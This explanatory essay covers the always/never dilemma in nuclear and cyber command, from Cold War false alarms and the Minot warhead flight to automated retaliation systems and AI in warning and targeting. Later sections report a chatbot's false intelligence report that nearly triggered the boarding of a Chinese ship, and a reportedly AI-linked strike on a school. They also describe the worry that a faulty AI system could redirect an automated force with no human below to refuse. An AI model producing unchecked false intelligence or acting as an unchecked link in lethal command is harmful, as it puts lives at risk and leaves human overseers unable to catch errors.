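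Some of the dangers in 1962 came from routines that nobody thought to stop. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just armed its missiles. Reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union also continued, and one pilot strayed into Siberian airspace.

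During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rewired their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. This made the missiles quicker to fire, but it removed the safeguard against an unauthorised launch by the officers themselves. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators.

On 28 October, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating such an attack, and a satellite came into view near Cuba at about the same time, which made the report look genuine. Officers discovered the mistake only after the expected explosion did not occur.

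Pessimists and optimists can both cite a near-accident as support for their theory, because a fault occurred but no disaster followed. Sagan's evidence about learning is harder for the optimists to explain, because their theory relies on organisations correcting their errors. He found that the commands did not change the relevant procedures after any of the incidents at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and NORAD, and that they repeated many of the same risky operations in the nuclear alert of October 1973.

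### False warnings from 1979 to 1983

False alarms at the lowest level were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that duty officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four times they moved to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which includes the president.

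A radar caused one of the four when it mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launched off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. Staff had been testing software with a simulated Soviet strike, which somehow reached the live display and other command posts. A memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) records how Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained to President Carter what had stopped the alarm. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and showed none. Some sensors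 also sent their data directly to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, where officers noticed the discrepancy within a minute. The conference assessing the warning dismissed it in less than six minutes.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles also went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its readiness. His account is more credible because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident for the person who most needed to know.

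Kimball also dates Brzezinski's 3 a.m. telephone call to June 1980, whereas Davis and the Archive's 2012 account place it in November 1979. June seems more likely, because the alarm of 3 June began at 2:26 a.m. and the reported total of 2,200 missiles fits the fault that caused that alarm.

NORAD tested its links to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then more, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD saw no sign of an attack and had no display of the messages it was sending. The command posts soon concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and each post was receiving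 something different. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. This caused another false alarm, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this alarm did not reach a threat assessment conference.

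Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because a bomber that takes off to escape an attack is still many steps from dropping a bomb. The senators were also concerned about the always side of the dilemma. Officers had quickly recognised the false data, but there was an air of confusion afterwards, and the senators asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals.

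GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the repairs. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, in most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first. This made a mistaken alert less likely but used up some of the few minutes available for the bombers to escape.

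The Soviet Union had its own false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, during a dispute over new missiles in Europe. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when his computers reported one American missile and then four more. According to Physics Today, Petrov thought that a real attack would begin with a barrage, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. A rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and satellites had caused the alarm.

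Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, points out that Soviet leaders would have decided whether to retaliate. Petrov spared them from having to make that decision within minutes, and nobody knows what they would have chosen. His main reason for dismissing the alarm was a guess about American strategy. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders, the same reasoning might have led him to dismiss a real attack.

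### Six warheads leave Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew believed that none of their missiles had warheads. The Center for Public Integrity, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the mistake went unnoticed for 36 hours and that this was the first known flight of a nuclear-armed bomber across the country without special high-level authorisation in nearly 40 years.

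Staff at Minot had decided to send a different rack of six missiles, but the documents that crews used each day still listed the original rack, which nobody had disarmed. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly. The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew should each have checked again. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reports that the B-52's navigator inspected only the unarmed rack under the other wing. At Barksdale the missiles sat on the tarmac for nine hours before a crew followed the procedure and found the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

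If each of the four crews at Minot had independently missed a live warhead once in every 100 checks, all four would have missed the same warhead only once in 100 million times. The failures were clearly not independent. Everyone involved thought the missiles were harmless, so skipping a check seemed safe.

The board found that the safeguards had weakened gradually. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hooking up the trailer before it was finished. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but now used a sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signature each time bomber weapons changed hands, but still required one for land-based missile warheads. Some crew members did not think "verify" meant they had to look.

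Inspectors had missed all this, so more inspections were not an obvious remedy. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that the board recommended fewer of them three and a half years later. The never requirement, as usually defined, held at Minot because nobody fired a weapon and none exploded, but for a day and a half nobody responsible for six nuclear warheads knew where they were.

### Losing contact with 50 missiles

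On 23 October 2010, a fault at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming affected the always side of the dilemma. Launch crews lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). These were one-ninth of the country's land-based missiles.

Five launch centres send the missiles electronic queries about their condition. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the queries had fallen out of step and blocked one another, as if 50 people were talking on one walkie-talkie frequency. Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. DefenceTalk reported that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s.

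According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*, the Air Force said that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles. It may have meant that aircraft could still have sent the launch command. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, disagreed, telling a panel that the Air Force had lost control of 50 missiles because of "one little circuit board". In 300 shifts he had seen a crew lose contact with a single missile three or four times. The Air Force's claim may be true, but the missiles would still have depended on their backup for 45 minutes, longer than the 30 minutes or so that a land-based missile from Russia would have taken to arrive.

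The fault may also have affected the "never" side of the dilemma. *Out of Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes a journalist's account that the missiles' status affected security systems such as intrusion alarms.

Sagan thinks military organisations neglect the always requirement in larger ways as well. US Navy leaders did not want the Polaris submarine missile, because they feared it would take money from their traditional programmes, and its supporters had to seek the backing of a civilian committee. In the 1970s the Soviet Navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable to one of its missile submarine bases and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. The Americans found and tapped the cable and used what they learned to follow Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific, which were much less safe from attack than their commanders believed.

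### When backups add danger

Sagan's best example of a harmful backup is the bomber that crashed at Thule in Greenland. The United States had a radar there to warn of Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, commanders would not know whether its communications had failed or an attack had destroyed it, so NORAD installed sensors that would detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own warning source and kept a B-52 circling overhead. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons. If it had crashed on the base and one of them had exploded, all three sources would have falsely indicated an attack, because the radar and the bomber would have gone silent and the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion.

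The bombs at Thule did not produce a nuclear explosion, so this chain of events remained hypothetical. But the accident happened to an aircraft whose job was to make the warning system more reliable.

A backup can also hide a fault. Suppose each of two radio links is down 1% of the time, because technicians repair it promptly. If the links fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. Now suppose the second link works so well that nobody notices when the first one breaks, and the first is down half the time. Both are then down 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often, although the station still appears to have two links.

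In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan later simulated in *How a System Backfires*. They include common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards, and social shirking, in which each person relies on the others. If one guard notices 90% of intruders, two equally alert guards working independently will miss only 1%. But if each relaxes and notices only 60%, together they will miss 16%, more than the 10% that one alert guard would miss.

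The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Sagan applies this idea to countries. He would help new nuclear states make their weapons safer, but fears that too much help might convince them they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that such an effect follows from its assumptions, but not how often it happens at real bases. Backups also clearly helped in 1979 and 1980, when data sent directly from the sensors, bypassing the faulty equipment, exposed NORAD's errors.

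### Design, luck or too few trials?

No accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion is known to have occurred. Waltz argues that this is because states want to keep control of their weapons, and that all of them managed to do so even when their forces were new and crude. Sagan compares the superpowers' experience to crossing thin ice, and thinks one successful crossing is no reason to expect another.

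A clean record of this length cannot rule out a substantial annual risk, so it helps to look at how the close calls ended. In November 1979 and June 1980, people checked the warnings with equipment provided for that purpose, and it worked. Brown was justified in counting this in the system's favour. The Tampa alarm was less reassuring, because nobody identified it as false until the predicted explosion failed to happen. Petrov's case falls in between, because he had good reasons to doubt the warning but could not be sure.

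The timing was also fortunate. Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly in 1979 or 1980 if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the two countries had been in a serious crisis. Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, suggests that some Cold War near misses ended safely more through luck than good management. He worries most about several unlikely faults coinciding with a crisis.

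Precautions on one side could also alarm the other. Soviet warning crews might have seen American bombers preparing to take off and raised their own alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

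The figures from 1979 and 1980 provide little evidence about the cases that matter most. Officers resolved nearly all of the 147 possible threats at the first level. Only four reached the second, and none went further. Even if those four were typical, the chance that the next threat to reach the second level would go on to the president could be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. None of them happened during a crisis like that of 1962. The record is therefore good evidence that the warning system could handle a single fault in peacetime, but weak evidence of how it would handle several faults in a crisis.

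In the passage that Milan reproduces, Sagan wrote that the commands had performed "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed the problems to limits on how safe any organisation can be, not to incompetence.

Sagan's remedy was to demand less of military organisations. He wanted the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, with the warheads disassembled, stored away from the missiles and under civilian control. In *On the Brink*, a later book review, he argued that no sensible policy required more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. Disassembled warheads would be safer but slower to use, like the early bombs that crews assembled on the way to the target. Retaliation would also depend on people and roads that might not survive an attack.

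## What if a valid order is a mistake?

Sagan's slower arsenal would also give a president more time to discover that a warning was false. Codes don't help with that, because they show only who sent an order and that nobody has altered it. A president who has misread a crisis can still send an authentic order.

The case for leaving valid but mistaken orders out of the never requirement is mostly practical. A crew can check a code, but nobody can give it a test for whether a nuclear attack is wise, and crews that stopped to judge would be less likely to carry out a proper order. The argument is also democratic, since voters choose the president but not the missile crews.

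Davis accepts that crews must be able to rely on an order, but he wants the system around the president to make a bad order less likely. He was a nuclear analyst in the Pentagon during the Cold War, and he thinks its priorities no longer fit. More countries now have nuclear weapons, a crisis could involve three or four of them, and the command system depends on software too complex for anyone to verify fully. Yet the procedures still favour haste. He quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said in 2016 that the launch system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and "not designed to debate the decision."

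Davis supports modernising the nuclear arsenal and opposes further cuts in strategic weapons. He calls his essay a think piece and says a full study might change his mind. His proposals deal with two mistakes, which he calls "ill-informed" and "unwise" use. Ill-informed use includes retaliating against an attack that isn't happening, while unwise use includes starting a nuclear war in a rage, which a president might do even with excellent information.

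### Launch under attack

Launch under attack is the practice most likely to cause a nuclear war because of bad information. The president orders the land-based missiles to be fired before the enemy's warheads can destroy them, so a false report of an attack could lead the president to start a war by mistake.

Suppose officials finish briefing the president 12 minutes after the enemy launches, soon after radars confirm the launch, and sending the order, authenticating it and firing the missiles takes another eight minutes. If the enemy's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has ten minutes to decide. If a submarine's missile arrives in 15 minutes, the same procedure takes too long even if the president decides instantly.

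Citing Blair and George Lee Butler, a former head of Strategic Air Command, Davis writes that launch under attack was the operational default during the Cold War, whatever policymakers intended. Most strategists, he writes, deplore relying on it but want to keep the technical capability. The capability has some value even if no president ever uses it, because an enemy planning to destroy the silos cannot be sure the missiles will still be in them.

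Davis would allow launch under attack only during an extreme alert, and even then he would not make it the default. A default puts the burden on the person who wants to wait. If every briefing and checklist is written on the assumption that the missiles will be launched before the incoming warheads land, a president with doubts has to stop a process that is already under way.

A warning is more likely to be true in a severe crisis, which supports his exception, although leaders are also most likely to misread a warning when they are frightened. In the earlier satellite example, an alarm meant only a 9% chance of a real attack because the chance beforehand was 1 in 1,000. If the chance beforehand were 1 in 10, the same alarm would mean a 92% chance.

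That reasoning works only if the leader's estimate before the alarm is sound. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data, which tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. A leader who trusted such a program might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 before an alarm, when it was really 1 in 1,000. An alarm that should raise the leader's estimate to 9% would then raise it to 92%.

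### A second vote

Restricting launch under attack would do little to restrain a president who is well informed but reckless, because advisers cannot veto an order. Davis proposes requiring a president to get the consent of an independent authority before using nuclear weapons first. He suggests congressional leaders or the secretary of defense for this role, and would waive the requirement if Congress had already agreed to nuclear use.

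Davis's example is Richard Nixon's last days as president in 1974, when Nixon was drinking heavily, sleeping badly, and depressed and anxious over Watergate. According to press accounts that Davis cites, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told the military not to act on White House orders, particularly nuclear ones, unless he or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Schlesinger later told an interviewer that he had only wanted to protect the chain of command from "hotheaded free-lancers" in the White House. Davis suspects that Schlesinger chose these words carefully because he knew the limits of his constitutional authority. If the press accounts are right, White House orders to the military briefly needed a second official's approval, but Schlesinger had imposed this requirement himself without telling Congress or the public.

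One objection to a second vote is that it weakens the always side, because a proper order then needs two people to be alive, in contact and willing. If each has an independent 0.9 probability of being available after an attack, the probability that both are available is 0.81. An enemy could also block the order by killing either one.

Davis avoids most of this objection by limiting the rule to first use, so a president retaliating for a nuclear attack would still act alone. The rest of the objection concerns allies. The United States has long threatened to use nuclear weapons if an enemy overran its allies with conventional forces, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that Washington would trade New York for Paris. This threat is already hard to believe, and it might become less credible if two people had to agree to carry it out. But an enemy might take the threat more seriously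 if Congress had endorsed it in advance, which Davis's rule allows.

Limiting the rule to first use also leaves a gap. A president who believes a false warning thinks of the launch as retaliation, so the rule would not seem to apply. Congress could close the gap by requiring a second person's consent to any launch before a nuclear explosion on American or allied territory. But both people would then have to decide within those ten minutes, using the same false report, so the requirement would protect less against a false warning than against one person's bad judgement.

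Davis would add a check further down the chain of command by having Congress and the president warn officers that a White House order may be unlawful if it comes without evidence of a deliberate decision. Officers could look for that evidence without having to judge whether a war is wise. In a launch under attack, though, a correct order might leave little more evidence of deliberation than a rash one.

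### Why leaders prefer locks

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, offers an explanation of why governments have spent so much on codes and so little on checks of this kind. It distinguishes the integrity of command from its soundness. Command has integrity if forces act only on genuine orders, which codes and protected communications are meant to ensure. Checks on soundness examine the order itself, for example by requiring several people to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. The paper also discusses containment, which limits how much of a force any one compromised commander or computer can reach.

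Torges argues that leaders have good reason to fund integrity and containment, because both protect their own control. Soundness checks, however, constrain the leader, who usually has to approve them. American practice fits this argument well. Kennedy's coded locks stopped allies and officers from using weapons without his authorization, and the two-person rule binds the crews but not the president.

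A president might also resist a second vote for fear that retaliation would fail, so resistance alone doesn't prove that leaders are protecting their power. Davis's proposal partly separates the two motives because it doesn't change the rules for retaliation. A president who worried only about retaliation would have little reason to oppose the proposal, though one who worried about allies still might.

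Subordinates who might refuse an order provide some check on whether it is sound, even if the leader never agreed to one. Torges fears that automation will remove this safeguard. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly beside a crewed fighter as "loyal wingmen", replacing human pilots who could have questioned, stalled or refused an order. If computers also replaced the officers who direct the drones, and then the officers above them, a hacker, a coup plotter or a faulty AI system at the top could redirect the whole force with no one below to resist.

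### Perimeter

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to switch the system on. It then used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to monitor for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

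Perimeter was designed to meet the always requirement when an attack had killed everyone entitled to give an order. It served much the same purpose as American pre-delegation, but the American commander in the Atlantic could infer an attack from silence alone, whereas Perimeter also needed physical signs of an explosion. The added condition made a mistake less likely, but a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whatever its cause, could have met both conditions at once by setting off the sensors and cutting the link. The official in the bunker would then have been the last safeguard, probably with very little information besides what the system provided.

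Such a system may even have helped the never side. Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. This benefit depends on leaders trusting the system and on the system not activating when there has been no attack.

Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington (cited in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). They say hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less and less time to respond.

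### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Perimeter was meant for retaliation. Schwartz, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, studied whether an aggressor could use automation to make nuclear threats work. Such threats are hard to believe when the target also has nuclear weapons, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists often compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Giving a computer the decision to launch might have the same effect, since the prospect of retaliation would not stop it unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

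Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses in advance. Every participant read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. He did not mention nuclear weapons, though participants read that Russia had many.

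Participants then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed his line. In the non-automated condition, he would make the final decision. In the automated condition, AI would launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and participants read that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order and, in the automated condition, that the system was on.

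The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, and about 400 read each explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060. It was a harder test because it left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, involved 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

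Explicit threats, automated or not, were more persuasive than the vague one. In the first study, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35% after the vague threat and 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. But explicit threats also made participants see Russia as more dangerous, increased their support for defence spending and reduced their support for nuclear disarmament, so these threats would also harm the aggressor later.

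The effect of automation itself is the difference between the two explicit threats.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, first study | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the line | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | 0.18 points higher on a 7-point scale |
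| Perceived chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the second study, automation again made the threat more credible to the public. It also seemed to make people less willing to cross the line, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether a computer or Putin was in charge, so automation did not make the threat noticeably more credible to them. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates for a computer, because nobody can bargain with it, or that they expected backing down to be easier to explain to voters.

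The evidence from MPs is fairly thin. The p-value was about 0.01 for the nine-point difference and about 0.04 for the difference on the seven-point scale. The paper's wording suggests that these tests were one-sided, meaning they covered only an effect in the predicted direction. If so, two-sided tests would give about 0.02 and 0.08, and the second would miss the usual 0.05 threshold. Still, MPs are much closer to real decisions than the public is. Because they found no effect on credibility, Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited".

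Automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if NATO obeyed. On these averages, obeying reduced the perceived risk no more with the computer than with Putin, so participants had no extra reason to obey. Yet they became more reluctant to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz found that credibility explained just over a quarter of that change. Much of the rest may simply be dread of a machine with nuclear weapons, which could fade as people got used to the idea.

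The experiments may also have made the automated threat more believable than it would be in a real crisis, because participants learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on. A real leader could secretly keep an override, and the other side would have reason to suspect it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could weaken the threat.

Removing the human check makes the threat credible, but it also lets a false report trigger a launch. Suppose Russia's sensors wrongly report NATO aircraft on one day in 1,000, and the crisis lasts 100 days. With no human check, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If an officer dismissed nine out of ten false reports, it would be about 1%. But an officer who can dismiss a false report can also refuse to act on a true one, which is the possibility the aggressor wanted to remove. Schwartz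 and Horowitz say their results do not suggest that any state should build such a system.

### Keeping people in control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the American and Chinese presidents, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz's list of countries with policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command includes China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

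These commitments are not binding, and they cover only the last step. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A president could keep full control of the decision while AI shaped nearly everything the president knew about the attack.

AI could also improve that information. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs might compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect a failing sensor. If they work, the warning system could miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms, which would help both sides of the dilemma. But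 recognising a missile is easier than knowing why someone fired it. Developers can test their software on many real launches, but there has never been a large nuclear attack for a system to learn from.

Officers may also trust the software too much. Petrov dismissed his computers' warning in 1983 partly because he knew the satellites were unreliable. An officer whose system had been accurate for ten years would have less reason to doubt it, and might well be right to trust it on an ordinary night.

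Specialists have therefore begun to ask what human control requires in practice. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for cooperative security agreements that would turn this principle into operational safeguards. In November 1979, officers caught a false alarm partly through sensor data that bypassed NORAD. Governments could agree on a similar safeguard by keeping at least one source of warning that reaches decision-makers without passing through AI.

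In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, published *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which urged every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine nuclear and related systems for ways that weapons could be used accidentally, inadvertently or without authorisation. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. NTI doubts that either assumption holds for AI, which commercial firms develop quickly and largely outside government control. It also thinks that a person at the end of the process may have little real control if AI has sped events up so much that only AI can keep up.

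A review of this kind checks whether the system is sound without giving anyone a veto over a particular order, so leaders should find it easier to accept than a second vote. It also adds no delay during an attack. Its weakness is that it relies on the governments under review to act on its findings, many of which will be secret.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an error by an AI chatbot brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military saying that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

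*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and it got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

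CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

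If the account is accurate, people were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the questions, other people read the report, and officers decided to send the aircraft. An order to board would have been valid and consistent with a promise to keep humans in control. But most of these people reviewed only the report, not the evidence behind it. The usual format probably made this worse, because readers associated it with work that a trained analyst had checked. Adding more readers would have helped little. Officials caught the mistake by going back to the original intelligence.

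CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked for an inquiry into an American strike at Minab in Iran, where an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Agahi writes that the strike, on 28 February, hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. AI's role in the strike is still unproven, but if the reports are right, nobody rechecked the evidence in time.

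Ships are slow, so the officials who stopped the boarding could check the intelligence while the aircraft were on their way. A president considering launch under attack would have only a few minutes to make the same check.

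## Does the dilemma arise for weapons that are not nuclear?

Boarding the Chinese ship would have been a conventional operation, yet one of CNN's sources thought it had almost started a war. Whether non-nuclear weapons also pose the always/never dilemma is disputed. Feaver himself has argued that cyber weapons, meaning code that disrupts or destroys computer systems or the machinery they control, do not. In their 2017 chapter, Feaver and Geers write that if cyber attacks "do not pose an existential threat to American society", they do not pose the dilemma either.

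Elsewhere in the chapter they write, more cautiously, that the dilemma will not apply to cyber weapons "quite like it applies in the nuclear domain", and that cyber attacks pose no apocalyptic threat "at least not yet". On this reading, cyber weapons might pose a milder dilemma.

### The argument about advance authority

Speed, surprise and specialised technology led American presidents to consider giving nuclear commanders authority in advance, and Feaver and Geers find all three in cyber conflict. Code crosses a network almost instantly, so the damage may come before a commander has looked at any evidence. The best attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows about, so it is hard to list in advance the situations in which a commander may act. Few politicians understand the technology. Hayden, the former CIA director, pointed out in 2010 that a president can decide to bomb a factory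 at any time, whereas a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years to prepare. Politicians may have a better chance of getting what they want if they write their guidance long before a crisis.

If speed were all that mattered, cyber commanders would need more freedom than nuclear commanders ever had. Authority to use cyber weapons would have to extend further down the chain of command, under looser conditions. Sometimes even that would be too slow, and a computer would have to respond by itself.

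It is often hard to tell who is behind a cyber attack. A ballistic missile has "a return address", while most cyber investigations end at a hacked and abandoned computer. Cyber attacks also do less harm than nuclear ones, and the harm is often temporary and sometimes reversible. Presidents accepted the risks of nuclear pre-delegation because the alternative might have been no retaliation at all. In a cyber crisis the president would probably be alive and reachable, so Feaver and Geers expect cyber commanders to have more trouble making the case for pre-delegation.

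The chapter compares cyber attacks to electrons moving at close to the speed of light, but later observes that operations usually move at human speed, through many steps that defenders can spot. Both descriptions can be right, because an intruder may spend a year getting into a power company's computers and a second switching them off. The time defenders have depends on when they notice the intrusion.

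### Why defence is different

Feaver and Geers conclude that any advance authority should mainly cover defence, because a defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it. In 2008 the Pentagon found such code on the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not determine which one. But they knew the code had arrived on a USB flash drive, so the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide.

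Suppose an officer is 95% sure that an attack is under way and, if it is, 60% sure which country is responsible. Even if a wrongful block did as much harm as a missed attack, 95% would be more than enough to justify blocking. But the probability that the suspected country is attacking is only 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. If hitting an innocent country is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the officer should be more than 90% sure before retaliating, so 57% is not enough.

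The chapter considers limited counterstrikes for cases where blocking fails. Ideally, Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force, would stop only the malicious process on the attacking computer. Shutting down the whole computer is riskier because the same machine might also serve a hospital. Feaver and Geers suggest that a counterstrike in hot pursuit should disrupt a computer only when nothing else can stop a grievous attack, and that significant retaliation should require knowing firmly who was responsible.

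They thought some automation of defence was inevitable. By October 2026 a US Army task force had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such a team would make far more decisions than people could check. If it made 100,000 blocking decisions a day and one in 10,000 was wrong, it would block legitimate traffic ten times a day. A government could tolerate that, but not ten counterattacks a day on innocent computers.

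### Do the stakes have to be existential?

The two demands conflict whatever the size of the stakes. A second lock in series makes improper use less likely but also blocks more proper orders, whether it guards a hydrogen bomb or a computer virus.

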